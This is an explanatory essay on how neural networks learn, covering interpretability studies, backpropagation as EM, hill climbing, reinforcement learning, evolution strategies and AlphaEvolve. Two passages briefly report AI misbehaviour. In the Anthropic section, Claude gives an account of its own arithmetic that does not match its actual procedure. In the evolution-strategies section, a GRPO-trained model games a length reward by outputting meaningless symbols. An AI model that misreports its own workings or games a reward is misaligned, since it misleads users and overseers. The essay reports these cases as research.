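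The example also shows why this result is weaker than DeLong's description of language models as kernel smoothers. A smoother averages the known values, so with a single known value of 6, its output would always be 6. The model here produces outputs well beyond the value it was trained on. In a deep network, the overlap also depends on everything the network has learned, including any complicated procedures. Domingos's weights *a*ᵢ can also vary with the new input, unlike those in an ordinary kernel machine. His theorem describes how the training examples contributed to an answer, but not what calculation the finished network carries out.

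### Procedures that researchers found inside networks

The best evidence about those calculations comes from mechanistic interpretability, a field in which researchers try to work out a network's procedure from its parameters and internal numbers. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues did this for a small transformer they had trained on modular addition. The task was to add two numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after dividing by 113, like adding hours on a 113-hour clock. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and kept the rest for testing.

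The network had learned to treat the numbers as angles. It turned each input into sines and cosines and used trigonometric identities to get the sine and cosine of the sum of the two angles. It then scored each possible answer by the cosine of the difference between its angle and the sum. The right answer scores 1 because the difference is zero. If the 113 numbers were spread once around the circle, the neighbouring answers would score 0.998, which is hard to distinguish from 1. But the network did the same calculation at several frequencies, going around the circle a different number of times for each, and only the right answer scores 1 at all of them.

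Nanda and colleagues found sines and cosines in the network's numbers, then tested whether the network used them. Its performance collapsed when they removed the few frequencies it used, but improved slightly on the test pairs when they removed everything else. This is an intervention in Pearl's sense, and much better evidence than a correlation.

They also followed the network through training. It memorized the training pairs early on but still failed on the others. The trigonometric procedure then developed gradually alongside the memorized answers. The memorized answers faded and the test errors disappeared only after the procedure was in place. The researchers attribute this change partly to weight decay, a common technique that steadily shrinks the parameters, because the procedure needed smaller parameters than the memorized answers did. Curve fitting therefore produced first a table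 of memorized answers and then an algorithm in the same network.

Other researchers have looked for models of a situation rather than procedures for arithmetic. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a transformer, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves from games of Othello. They never showed it a board or told it the rules, but it learned to predict legal moves almost without error. They then trained probes, which are small separate networks that read information from a larger network's internal numbers, to identify what was on each square of the board. The probes got fewer than 2% of the squares wrong, compared with about a quarter for probes of an untrained network.

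A good probe doesn't prove that the network uses the information. The researchers therefore altered the network's internal numbers so that the probe would read one disc as the other colour. The network's predictions changed to moves that were legal on the altered board. This worked even for boards that can't occur in a real game, which is hard to explain if the network was just recalling similar games. Its internal board also meets part of Pearl's demand for a model, since changing one part of it had the appropriate consequences.

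Both these networks were tiny and had narrow tasks. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial language model. They built a more readable approximation of it, traced how its internal features influenced one another, and checked the results by changing features in the original model.

When Claude added 36 and 59, one pathway estimated the approximate size of the sum, while another computed its last digit, 5, from the final digits 6 and 9. Together they gave 95. When researchers asked how it had done the sum, Claude instead described the method taught in school, with carrying. A model's own explanation is therefore poor evidence of its procedure. The procedure mixes calculation and lookup, because the model seems to have memorized how pairs of final digits combine and to use this for any numbers with those endings.

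The Anthropic team also asked Claude for a second line to rhyme with one ending in "grab it". Before Claude wrote the first word of the new line, features for the possible last word "rabbit" were already active. When the researchers suppressed them, Claude wrote a different line that ended in "habit". So a model that produces one token at a time can prepare for a word several tokens ahead. However, the method gave the researchers a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even those explanations covered only part of what the model was doing.

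### Good predictions without the underlying law

In 2025, Keyon Vafa and colleagues tested whether training would find a law we already know. They simulated planets orbiting stars according to Newton's law of gravitation and trained a transformer to predict the planets' next positions. Its predictions were extremely accurate, including for solar systems it hadn't seen.

They then trained the model a little further to predict the force on a planet. This should have been easy if it had learned Newton's law in order to predict the orbits, but its force predictions were poor. The researchers used a program that searches for a simple formula behind a set of numbers. It found formulas that looked nothing like Newton's, and different ones for different samples of solar systems. The model seemed to be using a collection of shortcuts that worked for orbits but not for much else.

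This is strong evidence that accurate prediction doesn't imply knowledge of the underlying law, but weaker evidence that networks can't learn such laws, because this network didn't need one. Astronomers used Kepler's ellipses to predict planets' positions decades before Newton published his explanation. Vafa and colleagues found something similar in Othello. When they trained their models further to output the whole board, the models' boards were often wrong but frequently allowed the same next moves as the correct ones. The models kept the distinctions that mattered for predicting moves and were unreliable about the rest.

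Akarsh Kumar and colleagues, also in 2025, questioned whether networks with the same outputs are equally well organized inside. They used images from Picbreeder, a website where visitors repeatedly picked their favourite picture from a set of variations. A small network generated each picture by computing every pixel's colour from its coordinates. Over many generations, the visitors' choices led to pictures such as a skull and a butterfly. The researchers then used gradient descent to train networks of the same design to produce the same pictures.

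The two networks produced nearly identical outputs but differed internally. In the skull network that people had bred, changing a single parameter could open and close the mouth, while similar changes in the trained network mostly distorted the picture in meaningless ways. Kumar and colleagues called the trained network's representation fractured, because it handled things that belong together, such as the two halves of a symmetrical face, separately, and entangled, because it mixed up things that should be independent.

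They suspect that large language models have the same problem, and that this makes them worse at generalizing and at learning new things. The experiment doesn't show this. Each trained network had to reproduce just one picture, so training didn't reward it for being able to open the skull's mouth. A language model has to handle an enormous variety of texts, where reusing the same machinery helps. The experiment does show that a correct output doesn't guarantee a sensible internal structure.

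### When does training find a rule?

These studies suggest that training finds whatever structure helps to lower the loss on its data, sometimes a general rule and sometimes a patchwork of shortcuts. A general rule is more likely if many different examples depend on it and training discourages memorizing them separately. Modular addition with weight decay meets both conditions. In Othello, the legal moves depend on the positions of the discs, so keeping track of the board helps to predict them. Nothing comparable in the orbit model's training favored Newton's law. These conditions are a plausible reading of a handful of experiments, not an established theory, and we can't use them to predict what a large model will learn. The way Claude adds numbers suggests that we should expect a mixture of general rules and shortcuts.

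Curve fitting describes training reasonably well but describes the result poorly. In *The New Associationism*, the philosopher Rothschild (2026) draws the same distinction in a debate about human learning. Associationism is the theory that we learn by gradually forming and adjusting associations through experience, as Pavlov's dogs learned to expect food after hearing a bell. Its critics long argued that this mechanism was too weak to produce structured thought. Rothschild thinks their argument has nearly collapsed, because gradient descent also works by small corrections of errors and has produced systems that appear to reason. He argues that the way these systems work through a problem looks much more like reasoning than conditioning.

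His defence of associationism is modest. He grants that general-purpose networks don't recover Newton's laws from observations without special help, and he leaves it to psychology and neuroscience to determine whether AI is a good model of human learning. He also stresses that the learning rule isn't enough on its own. Researchers had to find ways to turn problems into ones that error correction can solve. For image generation, they add random noise to pictures and train a network to predict the noise. To produce a new picture, a program starts from pure noise and applies the network repeatedly, in a loop that wasn't part of the training. The network's design also provides some structure before training begins. A convolutional network processes every small area of an image in the same way, so it doesn't need to learn separately what an edge looks like in each corner.

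## Is training really hill climbing?

Of Kosko's five claims, the one about hill climbing has the most mathematics behind it. Kosko says that backpropagation and k-means clustering, a popular way to sort data into groups, are both special cases of expectation-maximization (EM), a standard statistical method that climbs a hill of probability. He therefore concludes that any intelligence in the two algorithms is "just ordinary statistics after all". He and his colleagues have published a proof that backpropagation is a special case of EM.

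### How EM climbs

EM fits a model when some of the data are missing. If we knew the missing data, we could easily find the best parameters, and if we knew the parameters, we could estimate the missing data. EM starts with a guess and alternates between these two steps. *Maximum Likelihood from Incomplete Data via the EM Algorithm* (Dempster, Laird and Rubin, 1977) gave the method its name and general theory.

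Their first example has 197 animals in four categories, with 125, 18, 20 and 34 animals. A genetic model gives the categories the probabilities ½ + *r*/4, (1 − *r*)/4, (1 − *r*)/4 and *r*/4, and the task is to find *r*. The first category is awkward because only part of its probability depends on *r*. Dempster and colleagues therefore treated it as two hidden categories, one with probability ½ and the other with probability *r*/4. Nobody knows how many of the 125 animals belong to each. Starting from *r* = 0.5, one round of EM goes like this:

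1. The expectation step, or E-step, estimates the missing data from the current parameters. The hidden categories have probabilities 0.5 and 0.125, so the second should contain a fifth of the 125 animals, or 25.
2. The maximization step, or M-step, finds the parameters that make the completed data most probable. There are now 25 + 34 = 59 animals in categories whose probability is proportional to *r*, and 18 + 20 = 38 in categories whose probability is proportional to 1 − *r*. The best value of *r* is 59/97, or about 0.608.

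The next round gives 0.624, and the values settle at about 0.627. The likelihood (the probability the model assigns to the observed data) becomes almost 15 times as high in the first round and rises by about 6% in the second.

The likelihood can never fall, and the reason also explains the result about backpropagation. Call the observed data *y*, the hidden data *h* and the parameters θ. By the definition of conditional probability, p(*y* | θ) = p(*h*, *y* | θ) / p(*h* | *y*, θ) for any possible *h*. We can take logarithms and average both sides over all possible *h*, weighting each by its probability under the current parameters θₙ. The left side doesn't depend on *h*, so averaging leaves it unchanged:

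log p(*y* | θ) = *Q*(θ) + *H*(θ)

*Q*(θ) is the average of log p(*h*, *y* | θ), the log-probability of the completed data. The M-step chooses the θ that maximizes *Q*. *H*(θ) is the average of −log p(*h* | *y*, θ), the loss from predicting the hidden data with θ when they follow θₙ.

This kind of loss is lowest for a forecaster who predicts the true probabilities. For example, if a coin lands heads 70% of the time, a forecaster who says 70% has an average loss of 0.61, compared with 0.69 for one who says 50% and 0.76 for one who says 90%. *H* is therefore lowest at θₙ, and changing the parameters can't lower it. Since the M-step doesn't lower *Q* either, the sum can't fall.

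The proof only requires the M-step to find a θ that doesn't lower *Q*, not the best θ. Dempster and colleagues called any method that meets this condition a generalized EM algorithm. They also warned that the likelihood might not reach its highest possible value even if it never falls. EM nearly always ends at a local maximum, but it can stop at a saddle point, which is a high point in one direction and a low point in another.

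### K-means, and how it gets stuck

K-means starts with a chosen number of centres. It assigns each data point to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats both steps until nothing changes.

Suppose the points are 1, 2, 9 and 10 and the centres start at 1 and 2. The first centre gets only the point 1, and the second gets the other three, so the centres move to 1 and 7. The point 2 is now closer to the first centre and switches. The centres move to 1.5 and 9.5, and no more points switch. The squared error, the sum of the squared distances between the points and their centres, is 113 after the first assignment and 38 after the first move. The second assignment reduces it to 14, and the second move reduces it to 1.

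K-means is a limiting case of EM in which each group's points follow a bell curve around its centre, all the curves have the same width and weight, and that width shrinks towards zero. EM calculates how likely a point is to belong to each group. With centres at 1 and 7 and a standard deviation of 5, the point 2 belongs to the nearer centre with a probability of 62%. With a standard deviation of 1, the probability is over 99.999%. As the width approaches zero, each point goes entirely to its nearest centre, as in k-means. *Noise Benefits in Expectation-Maximization Algorithms*, Osoba's 2013 dissertation, supervised by Kosko, covers k-means together with backpropagation and other EM algorithms.

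K-means can also get stuck. For example, the data could be the four corners of a rectangle 4 wide and 1 high, (0, 0), (4, 0), (0, 1) and (4, 1), with the centres starting at (2, 0) and (2, 1). The two bottom corners are closest to the bottom centre, which is already at their average, and the same is true at the top. Nothing moves, and the squared error stays at 16. Centres at (0, 0.5) and (4, 0.5) would reduce it to 1, but k-means can't reach them because every small move of the centres increases the error.

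The usual remedy is to try several starting points. With two different corners as the starting centres, k-means finds the good solution from four of the six possible pairs and gets stuck from the other two. If we pick a pair at random each time, the chance of getting stuck ten times in a row is about one in 59,000. Kosko acknowledges that EM almost always reaches the top of the nearest hill but not always the top of the highest one. The k-means example doesn't show whether large neural networks get stuck in the same way.

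### Backpropagation as generalized EM

Audhkhasi, Osoba and Kosko (2016), in *Noise-enhanced convolutional neural networks*, relate backpropagation to EM by treating the values of the network's hidden units as the missing data and the correct outputs *y* for given inputs *x* as the observed data. The two methods look quite different because backpropagation doesn't seem to have any missing data to fill in.

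The equation for EM then holds again, with *x* as an additional condition in every probability. *H* is lowest at the current parameters θₙ, and a smooth function has a slope of zero at its lowest point. The slope of *H* therefore drops out, which leaves

∇ log p(*y* | *x*, θ) = ∇*Q*(θ) at θ = θₙ

where ∇ stands for the list of slopes with respect to all the parameters. Backpropagation computes the left side. The right side is the direction in which a generalized EM algorithm would move if it took one small step up *Q* instead of finding its maximum. With the same step size, both methods change the parameters in exactly the same way.

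We can check the identity on the 197 animals. At *r* = 0.5, the slope of the log-likelihood is 125/2.5 − 38/0.5 + 34/0.5 = 42. With an estimate of 25 hidden animals, the slope of *Q* is 59/0.5 − 38/0.5, which is also 42. If we keep this estimate and move to *r* = 0.6, the slope of the log-likelihood is 9.7 and the slope of *Q* is 3.3. The slopes match only at the current parameters, so EM has to compute a new *Q* after each step.

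The identity requires the loss to be the negative logarithm of a probability. Adigun and Kosko (2019), in *Noise-boosted bidirectional backpropagation and adversarial learning*, call this condition backpropagation invariance. The condition holds for language models in pretraining and for other networks that output a probability for each possible answer and use the same kind of loss. It also holds for networks that output plain numbers and minimize the squared error, because minimizing the squared error is the same as maximizing the likelihood when the errors follow a bell curve.

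Audhkhasi and colleagues used the identity to speed up training. Under a theorem about EM, random noise speeds up the climb on average if it makes the data more probable under the model. They trained a small network on 1,000 images of handwritten digits and added noise of this kind to the correct answers. Over the first 15 iterations, the average loss on the training images was 39% lower than without noise, while noise not selected this way lowered it by only 4%. The benefit shrank as they used more images.

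The analogy is looser than the equation suggests. Audhkhasi and colleagues match the E-step to the network's forward pass. But an E-step uses the correct answer to estimate the hidden data, while a forward pass computes the hidden units' values from the input alone. In a standard network, the input determines these values, so there is nothing left to estimate. The proof applies only if we imagine that the hidden units behave randomly.

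EM's guarantee doesn't automatically apply to gradient descent either. Dempster and colleagues require that *Q* never falls, but gradient descent can overshoot and lower it if its steps are too long. With the 197 animals, the first step raises the log-likelihood by 2.4 at a step size of 0.002 but lowers it by 29 at a step size of 0.01.

Even if we accept the identity in full, it applies to any network with a differentiable likelihood, from the digit reader of 1989 to a transformer with a trillion parameters, so it can't explain why one can do so much more than the other. The shape of the hill depends on the architecture, the data and the objective, none of which the identity specifies. If we trained a transformer on text with all the words in random order, every correction would still be a step of generalized EM, but the model would learn little more than which words tend to occur together.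 Kosko is right that training follows the slope of a likelihood, but to conclude that the result is only ordinary statistics, he needs a further argument about the solution that training reaches.

### Training often goes downhill and stops early

In *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence* (1961), the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky described hill climbing as exploring around the current point, moving in the steepest direction, and repeating until nothing improves. Neural network training matches this description only on average.

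Wolfram used a much stricter form of hill climbing on a grid of simple logical rules. He changed one rule at random and kept the change only if the total error over the training examples didn't increase. After 50,000 random changes, the grid came close to computing the function he wanted. Ordinary network training goes on to the next few examples after each correction without checking whether the total error increased.

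As a result, the loss on the whole dataset often goes up. Suppose a model has one parameter *w* and two training examples, with losses (*w* − 2)² and (*w* − 4)². The average loss is lowest at *w* = 3, where it is 1. If the next step uses only the second example, the slope is −2, and a step size of 0.1 moves *w* to 3.2. The average loss rises to 1.04. Larger batches reduce this randomness. A slope estimated from 100 random examples has about a tenth of the error of a slope estimated from one. But checking every step against all the data would take an impractical amount of computation for a model trained on 33 trillion tokens of text.

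Developers stop training a large language model when they have used up their compute budget, so Kosko's claim that "all paths still end at the top of the hill" isn't true of these models. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that the most efficient way to use a fixed compute budget is to train a very large model and stop well before its loss has levelled off. Meta, which often trains smaller models for longer, reported in 2024 that its Llama 3 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters were still improving after 15 trillion tokens. Developers also usually shrink the step size towards the end of training, so a flat loss curve there can mean that the steps have become tiny, not that the model has reached a hilltop.

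Hill climbing therefore describes the general direction of training well, but not its individual steps or where it ends. This is a problem for Kosko's picture of machine learning as a series of "hilltop equilibria", since the best-known recent systems haven't reached such an equilibrium.

### Climbing towards a reward

Reinforcement learning climbs a different hill, whose height is the average score of the model's own attempts. An answer to a mathematics problem is either right or wrong, so there seems to be no slope to follow. But the probability that the model writes a particular answer does change smoothly with its parameters. If the model gives each answer *a* with probability p(*a*) and the answer's score is *R*(*a*), the slope of the average score is

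∇ Σ p(*a*) *R*(*a*) = Σ p(*a*) *R*(*a*) ∇ log p(*a*)

because the slope of p(*a*) equals p(*a*) times the slope of its logarithm. The right side is an average over the answers that the model itself would give. We can therefore estimate it by sampling some answers, scoring them, and using backpropagation to get the slope of each answer's log-probability. Researchers call this the policy gradient.

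A popular variant called GRPO compares several answers to the same question. If two out of eight are right, the average score is 0.25, so the right answers are 0.75 above average and the wrong ones 0.25 below. Training makes the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely, with larger changes for scores further from the average. If all eight are wrong, every answer's score equals the average, so the question provides no training signal.

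This is still hill climbing, but the objective is now a score instead of Kosko's hill of probability, and it is easy to choose a score that measures the wrong thing.

### Evolution strategies

Minsky also described a way to climb without computing slopes. It gives every parameter its own small random jitter, measures how the results vary with each one, and moves each parameter in the direction that seems to help. Evolution strategies are based on the same idea. Until recently, most researchers thought them hopeless for large language models. As *ESSAM* (2026) recounts, early work mainly applied evolutionary methods to small parts of a model. One experiment tuned just 325 parameters in the last layer.

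Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, applied the method to every parameter of models with up to eight billion. In each round they made 30 variants of a model by adding random noise to its parameters, and scored each variant on the training questions. They then expressed each score as the number of standard deviations above or below the average, and updated the model with the rule

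new θ = old θ + step size × average of (relative score × noise)

The parameters move towards the noise added to variants that scored better than average, and away from the noise added to those that scored worse. Suppose the only parameter, *w*, is at 0 and the score is −(*w* − 3)². Variants at 0.1 and −0.1 score −8.41 and −9.61, so both move *w* upwards. The method only runs the network forwards, which saves a lot of memory.

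The researchers tested it on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player has to reach a target from given numbers using basic arithmetic. For instance, 100 × (6 + 3) + 50 makes 950. They compared evolution strategies with GRPO and with PPO, an older reinforcement learning method, and gave each the same number of scored attempts. The results for four of their seven models, in percent of puzzles solved, were:

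| Model | Before | PPO | GRPO, 30 answers per question | Evolution strategies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 14.4 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | 31.2 | 55.1 | 52.8 | 66.8 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 0.4 | 11.2 | 13.0 | 16.8 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 8.1 | 42.8 | 51.3 | 61.2 |

Evolution strategies outperformed the other methods on all seven models, even though the researchers tuned the other methods for each model and used the same settings for evolution strategies on all of them. But they tested only one type of puzzle, and all the models had already been pretrained, so the results don't show that evolution strategies could replace backpropagation in pretraining.

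Surprisingly, 30 variants are enough. In a space of seven billion dimensions, 30 random directions give very little information about the slope. If the score rises evenly in one direction, each update moves about √(7,000,000,000 / 30), or 15,000, times as far sideways as uphill. The method can work only if nearly all of this sideways movement is harmless. Qiu and colleagues suggest that pretrained models may need to change in only a few independent ways to learn a new task. That would help explain why 30 variants are enough, but they leave the question to future work.

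Qiu and colleagues also found that GRPO and evolution strategies can lead a model to behave differently. They trained a model to give short answers, scoring each answer only on how close its length was to that of the shortest correct one. With GRPO, the model sometimes produced meaningless symbols of the right length, unless the researchers added a strong enough penalty for drifting away from the original model. With evolution strategies, this didn't happen in their runs, even without a penalty. The researchers think this is because evolution strategies improve the average score of many similar models, so a trick that works for only one precise setting of the parameters scores badly. They have no direct evidence for this yet.

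Evolution strategies need only one score for each variant, so they can also handle objectives that are awkward for ordinary gradient descent. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) used them to train models to judge their own knowledge. The score depends on how a model's answer to a question relates to its separate answer about whether it knows.

### AlphaEvolve searches over programs

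AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind presented in May 2025, does its hill climbing on computer programs instead of a network's parameters. A person provides a first program and an automatic test that scores it. A language model then reads some of the best programs so far and proposes changes. The system runs and scores the new versions, and a database keeps the promising ones for later rounds. The language model's parameters don't change.

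Its best-known result is a method for multiplying two 4 by 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The school method needs 64, and applying Volker Strassen's 1969 algorithm twice needs 49. Google DeepMind also tried the system on more than 50 open problems in mathematics. It matched the best known solution in about 75% of them and improved on it in about 20%. For example, it found an arrangement of 593 spheres that all touch a central sphere in 11 dimensions, one more than the previous record. Google reports that the system also found a scheduling rule that recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing resources, and that it sped up a central part of the training of Gemini, its language model, which shortened the whole training by 1%.

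AlphaEvolve deliberately keeps a variety of programs in its database, not just the best one, so it isn't a strict hill climber. Selection clearly contributes, though, because the results got worse when the researchers turned off the evolution and gave the language model the original program every time.

The language model helps the search identify which untried solutions resemble the good ones. Minsky thought hill climbing needed this, because searching with a score alone is no better than trying every possibility. Resemblance is hard to judge for programs, since changing one random character usually makes a program crash. A language model that has learned from a vast amount of code can suggest a different algorithm that still runs, so a single step can make a change that would take random mutation an astronomical number of attempts. However, the test has to be automatic, which rules out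 problems where nobody can write a program to recognise a better answer.

Kosko quotes Minsky's remark that hill climbing on one level may look like "sudden jumps of 'insight'" on another. The matrix result fits this fairly well. But just before that remark, Minsky doubted that any one simple mechanism, such as hill climbing, would be enough for an efficient and general problem-solver. He expected intelligent machines to combine different mechanisms in hierarchies. AlphaEvolve is such a hierarchy. To find the method with 48 multiplications, it rewrote a program that used gradient descent to search for multiplication methods, and a language model also trained by gradient descent proposed the changes.

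## Why does hill climbing not get stuck?

Kosko finds Minsky's 1961 paper humbling to read because so little has changed since. But in that paper Minsky expressed doubts about both hill climbing and faster computers, the two halves of Kosko's account. He estimated that an exhaustive search of chess would involve about 10¹²⁰ move choices, too many even for a computer made of all the particles in the galaxy. He concluded that "we cannot expect improvements in 'hardware' alone to solve all our problems".

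Minsky saw the appeal of hill climbing. It avoids exhaustive search, and the effort of finding the uphill direction grows only in proportion to the number of parameters. But the method needs a score that is a "reasonably smooth" function of the parameters, and he expected trouble on hard problems. The search could end on a false peak. Worse, it could reach a plateau, which he called a mesa, where small changes to the parameters don't affect the score and so don't show which way to go. He also warned that most interesting problems involving combinations get exponentially harder as the number of variables grows.

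Today's networks have billions of parameters and usually train without getting stuck. The reasons differ for each of Minsky's objections, and one of the problems he described has returned in reinforcement learning.

### False peaks

Training tries to lower the loss, so the equivalent of a false peak is a local minimum that isn't the lowest point overall. K-means got stuck in one with just two centres. A network has far more directions in which to escape.

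At a local minimum, the loss curves upwards in every direction. Suppose that at a level point, where all the slopes are zero, each direction is equally likely to curve up or down. With two parameters, a quarter of the level points would be minima. With 100 parameters, only about one in 10³⁰ would be. Nearly all the others would be saddle points, where the loss curves down in at least one direction.

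The directions aren't really independent, and the odds also depend on how high the loss is. In *Identifying and attacking the saddle point problem in high-dimensional non-convex optimization*, Dauphin, Gulcehre and colleagues (2014) used results from statistical physics that account for this. For random functions with many variables, level points with a high loss almost always have many directions leading down, while true minima tend to have a loss close to the lowest possible. A network's loss isn't a random function, so they tested the prediction on small image-classification networks. They searched for level points with Newton's method, which is attracted to both saddle points and minima, and found that level points with higher error had a larger share of directions leading down.

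Gradient descent moves away from saddle points, but this can take a long time. If the loss near a saddle point is *x*² − *y*² and the step size is 0.1, each step multiplies *y* by 1.2, so *y* grows from 0.001 to 1 in 38 steps. If the downward curve is a hundred times shallower, with −0.01*y*² in place of −*y*², the same growth takes about 3,500 steps. The loss barely changes for most of that time, so training appears to have reached a minimum. Dauphin and colleagues therefore blamed saddle points and the plateaus around them for much of the difficulty of training.

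Bad local minima do exist, though. In *Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, Safran and Shamir (2017) trained one small network to imitate another. They proved with the help of a computer that the loss has bad local minima when both networks have the same number of units, between 6 and 20. Gradient descent often ended up in these minima, and did so more often as the networks got larger. But giving the imitating network one extra unit made bad minima much rarer, and with two or more extra units, the researchers found none in 1,000 runs for each combination of sizes.

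Extra units help because each additional parameter adds a direction that might lead down, so a minimum of the smaller network may be only a saddle point of the larger one. *Theoretical insights into the optimization landscape of over-parameterized shallow neural networks* (2017) reported that, in experiments with 100 training examples, a landscape without bad minima became more likely as the number of parameters rose above 100. According to *Understanding the Double Descent Phenomenon in Deep Learning* (2024), such oversized networks also have many settings that fit the data almost perfectly, and researchers are still investigating why gradient descent finds them so easily.

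This explanation doesn't transfer directly to large language models. DeepSeek trained its largest model on about 20 tokens per parameter, so the model isn't oversized in the same sense. But training can still move in an enormous number of directions, and developers don't need to reach the lowest point, or any minimum, to get a useful model.

### Steps too long for a narrow valley

Step size also affects where gradient descent can settle. With the loss (*w* − 3)² from the first section, a step size of 1 made *w* jump between 0 and 6 forever. The curvature of that loss, the rate at which its slope changes, is 2. In general, gradient descent overshoots by a growing amount if the curvature is more than 2 divided by the step size. In textbook theory, steps should therefore be short enough to keep the curvature below this limit.

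Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) found in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* that network training usually doesn't stay below this limit. They measured the sharpness, the curvature in the most strongly curved direction, while training networks on all the data at every step. In one experiment the step size was 0.01, so the limit on sharpness was 200. The sharpness rose to 200, the parameters began to swing from one side of the valley to the other, and the loss jumped. But the swings didn't keep growing. The sharpness stayed close to the limit for the rest of training, and the loss kept falling over longer periods despite short-term rises. Steps short enough to avoid this would have made training on standard image data unreasonably slow.

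*Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (Cohen, Damian and colleagues, 2024) builds on earlier work by Damian to explain why swings across a valley in the loss die down. Imagine a valley that is narrow in some places and wide in others. If *x* is the distance from the valley floor and *v* the position along the valley, the loss is ½*S*(*v*)*x*², where *S*(*v*) is the sharpness at *v*. The slope along the valley is then ½*S*′(*v*)*x*², which is zero on the floor and grows with the square of the swings. The swings therefore push the parameters towards a wider part of the valley, where the swings die down again.

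The researchers derived equations for the path with the swings smoothed out, and found that the loss along it falls steadily. The equations accurately predicted the smoothed loss curves of several practical networks. They don't explain why the sharpness keeps rising, and they don't yet cover the usual practice of training on small batches.

Gradient descent can't get trapped in a false valley that is too narrow for its step size, because its steps overshoot the bottom until the parameters leave the valley, but it could still get trapped in a wide one.

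### Why pretraining rarely runs into plateaus

Minsky imagined a machine as a black box with adjustable inputs and a score. Nobody had a formula for the score, so the only way to learn about it was to try different inputs. But engineers who train a network know every operation inside it and can choose a loss with useful slopes.

The usual loss for language models, the negative logarithm of the correct token's probability, is a particularly good choice. The network gives every possible token a number and converts these numbers into probabilities. If the correct token has probability *p*, then raising its number slightly

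- lowers the loss at a rate of 1 − *p*
- raises the probability itself at a rate of *p*(1 − *p*)

When *p* is one in a million, the first rate is almost 1, the highest it can be, while the second is only about one in a million. The loss is steepest where the model is most wrong, and a score based on success would be nearly flat there. A test of whether the model ranks the correct token first would be flatter still, because its result doesn't change until that token becomes the most likely.

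The contrast is greater for longer answers. Suppose a model has to produce ten tokens in a row, and training raises the probability of each correct token from 10% to 20%. The loss per token falls from 2.3 to 1.6, a big improvement. The probability of getting the whole answer right rises from one in ten billion to one in ten million, so any practical test would show zero correct answers both times. Tests that score only the whole answer can also make an ability seem to appear suddenly in larger models.

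Training text also contains the correct next token at every position, so the model never has to find it by trial and error. Minsky's hill climber, in contrast, had to find a good answer before it could receive any reward.

### Why the difficulty doesn't explode

Minsky's third worry, exponential growth, is still justified for some problems. Suppose the input is 100 bits and the task is to tell whether a secret set of 50 of them contains an odd or even number of 1s. Someone who has identified 49 of the 50 bits still can't predict the answer better than a coin toss, so partial progress doesn't improve the predictions. Shai Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues showed in 2017 that gradient descent fails on problems like this because the slopes contain almost no information about the secret set.

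In a footnote to his paper, Minsky suggested why most practical tasks are easier. Claude Shannon had shown that an average function of *n* on-off inputs needs a circuit with about 2ⁿ/*n* contacts, or 36 million for 30 inputs. Minsky remarked that this "disaster" rarely occurs in machines that people want to build, probably because such machines combine functions that have already proved useful.

The same applies to text. A model predicts the next token better once it has learned some spelling, some grammar or a few facts. Each of these lowers the loss by itself, and the model can build more complicated abilities from them. In the problem with the secret set, no part lowers the loss until the model has all of them.

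### The plateau returns in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses an automatic check, which brings back the pass-or-fail score. A model that solves a problem in 1% of its attempts needs about a hundred attempts on average to earn its first reward, and one that succeeds once in a million attempts needs about a million. Developers often sample only eight answers per question. At a 1% success rate, about 8% of these groups contain a right answer, but at one in a million, fewer than one group in 100,000 does.

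As we saw with GRPO, a group in which every answer is wrong has no effect. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that the model therefore learns least from the hardest problems, although it would have to solve them to get beyond its current limits.

Pretraining makes reinforcement learning possible for language models. A model that picked ten tokens at random from GPT-2's vocabulary would produce a particular ten-token answer about once in 10⁴⁷ attempts. A pretrained model produces plausible answers from the start, and some of them are right. Go programs can start from random play because they have far fewer moves to choose from and because a program that plays against itself wins half its games however badly it plays, whereas a mathematics problem doesn't get easier when the model is weak.

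### Does reinforcement learning add new abilities?

If reinforcement learning can reward only what a model already does occasionally, it may not add anything new. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this by giving models many attempts at each problem before and after training. They counted a problem as solved if at least one attempt was right. The share of problems solved within *k* attempts is called pass@*k*. For a model with seven billion parameters, the results on competition mathematics were, in percent:

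| Training steps | Training problems, 1 attempt | Training problems, 256 attempts | New problems, 1 attempt | New problems, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

Training made the model much more likely to be right the first time, but with 256 attempts at each problem it solved slightly fewer problems than before. The pattern was the same in programming and in problems with pictures. Of the 30 problems in one mathematics competition, a trained model solved 19, while the original model solved those 19 and four others.

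A model with enough attempts could get a numerical answer right by luck. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind the original model's correct answers to 25 school problems that it rarely solved, and found at least one valid solution for 24 of them. They concluded that reinforcement learning makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce. But distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's answers, let a model solve more problems than before, even when both versions had many attempts.

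One reply is that pass@256 is a poor test of whether a model has learned something new. If a problem's success rate is *p*, the chance of solving it within 256 attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)²⁵⁶, which is practically 1 when *p* = 1/8. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) argues that most of the training therefore can't raise pass@256, because it goes to problems that the model has solved at least once in eight attempts. It can still lower pass@256 by concentrating the model's answers on a few solutions. In the paper's experiments, the last 15 of 20 rounds through the training data raised pass@1 on two hard tests from 37.3% to just 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

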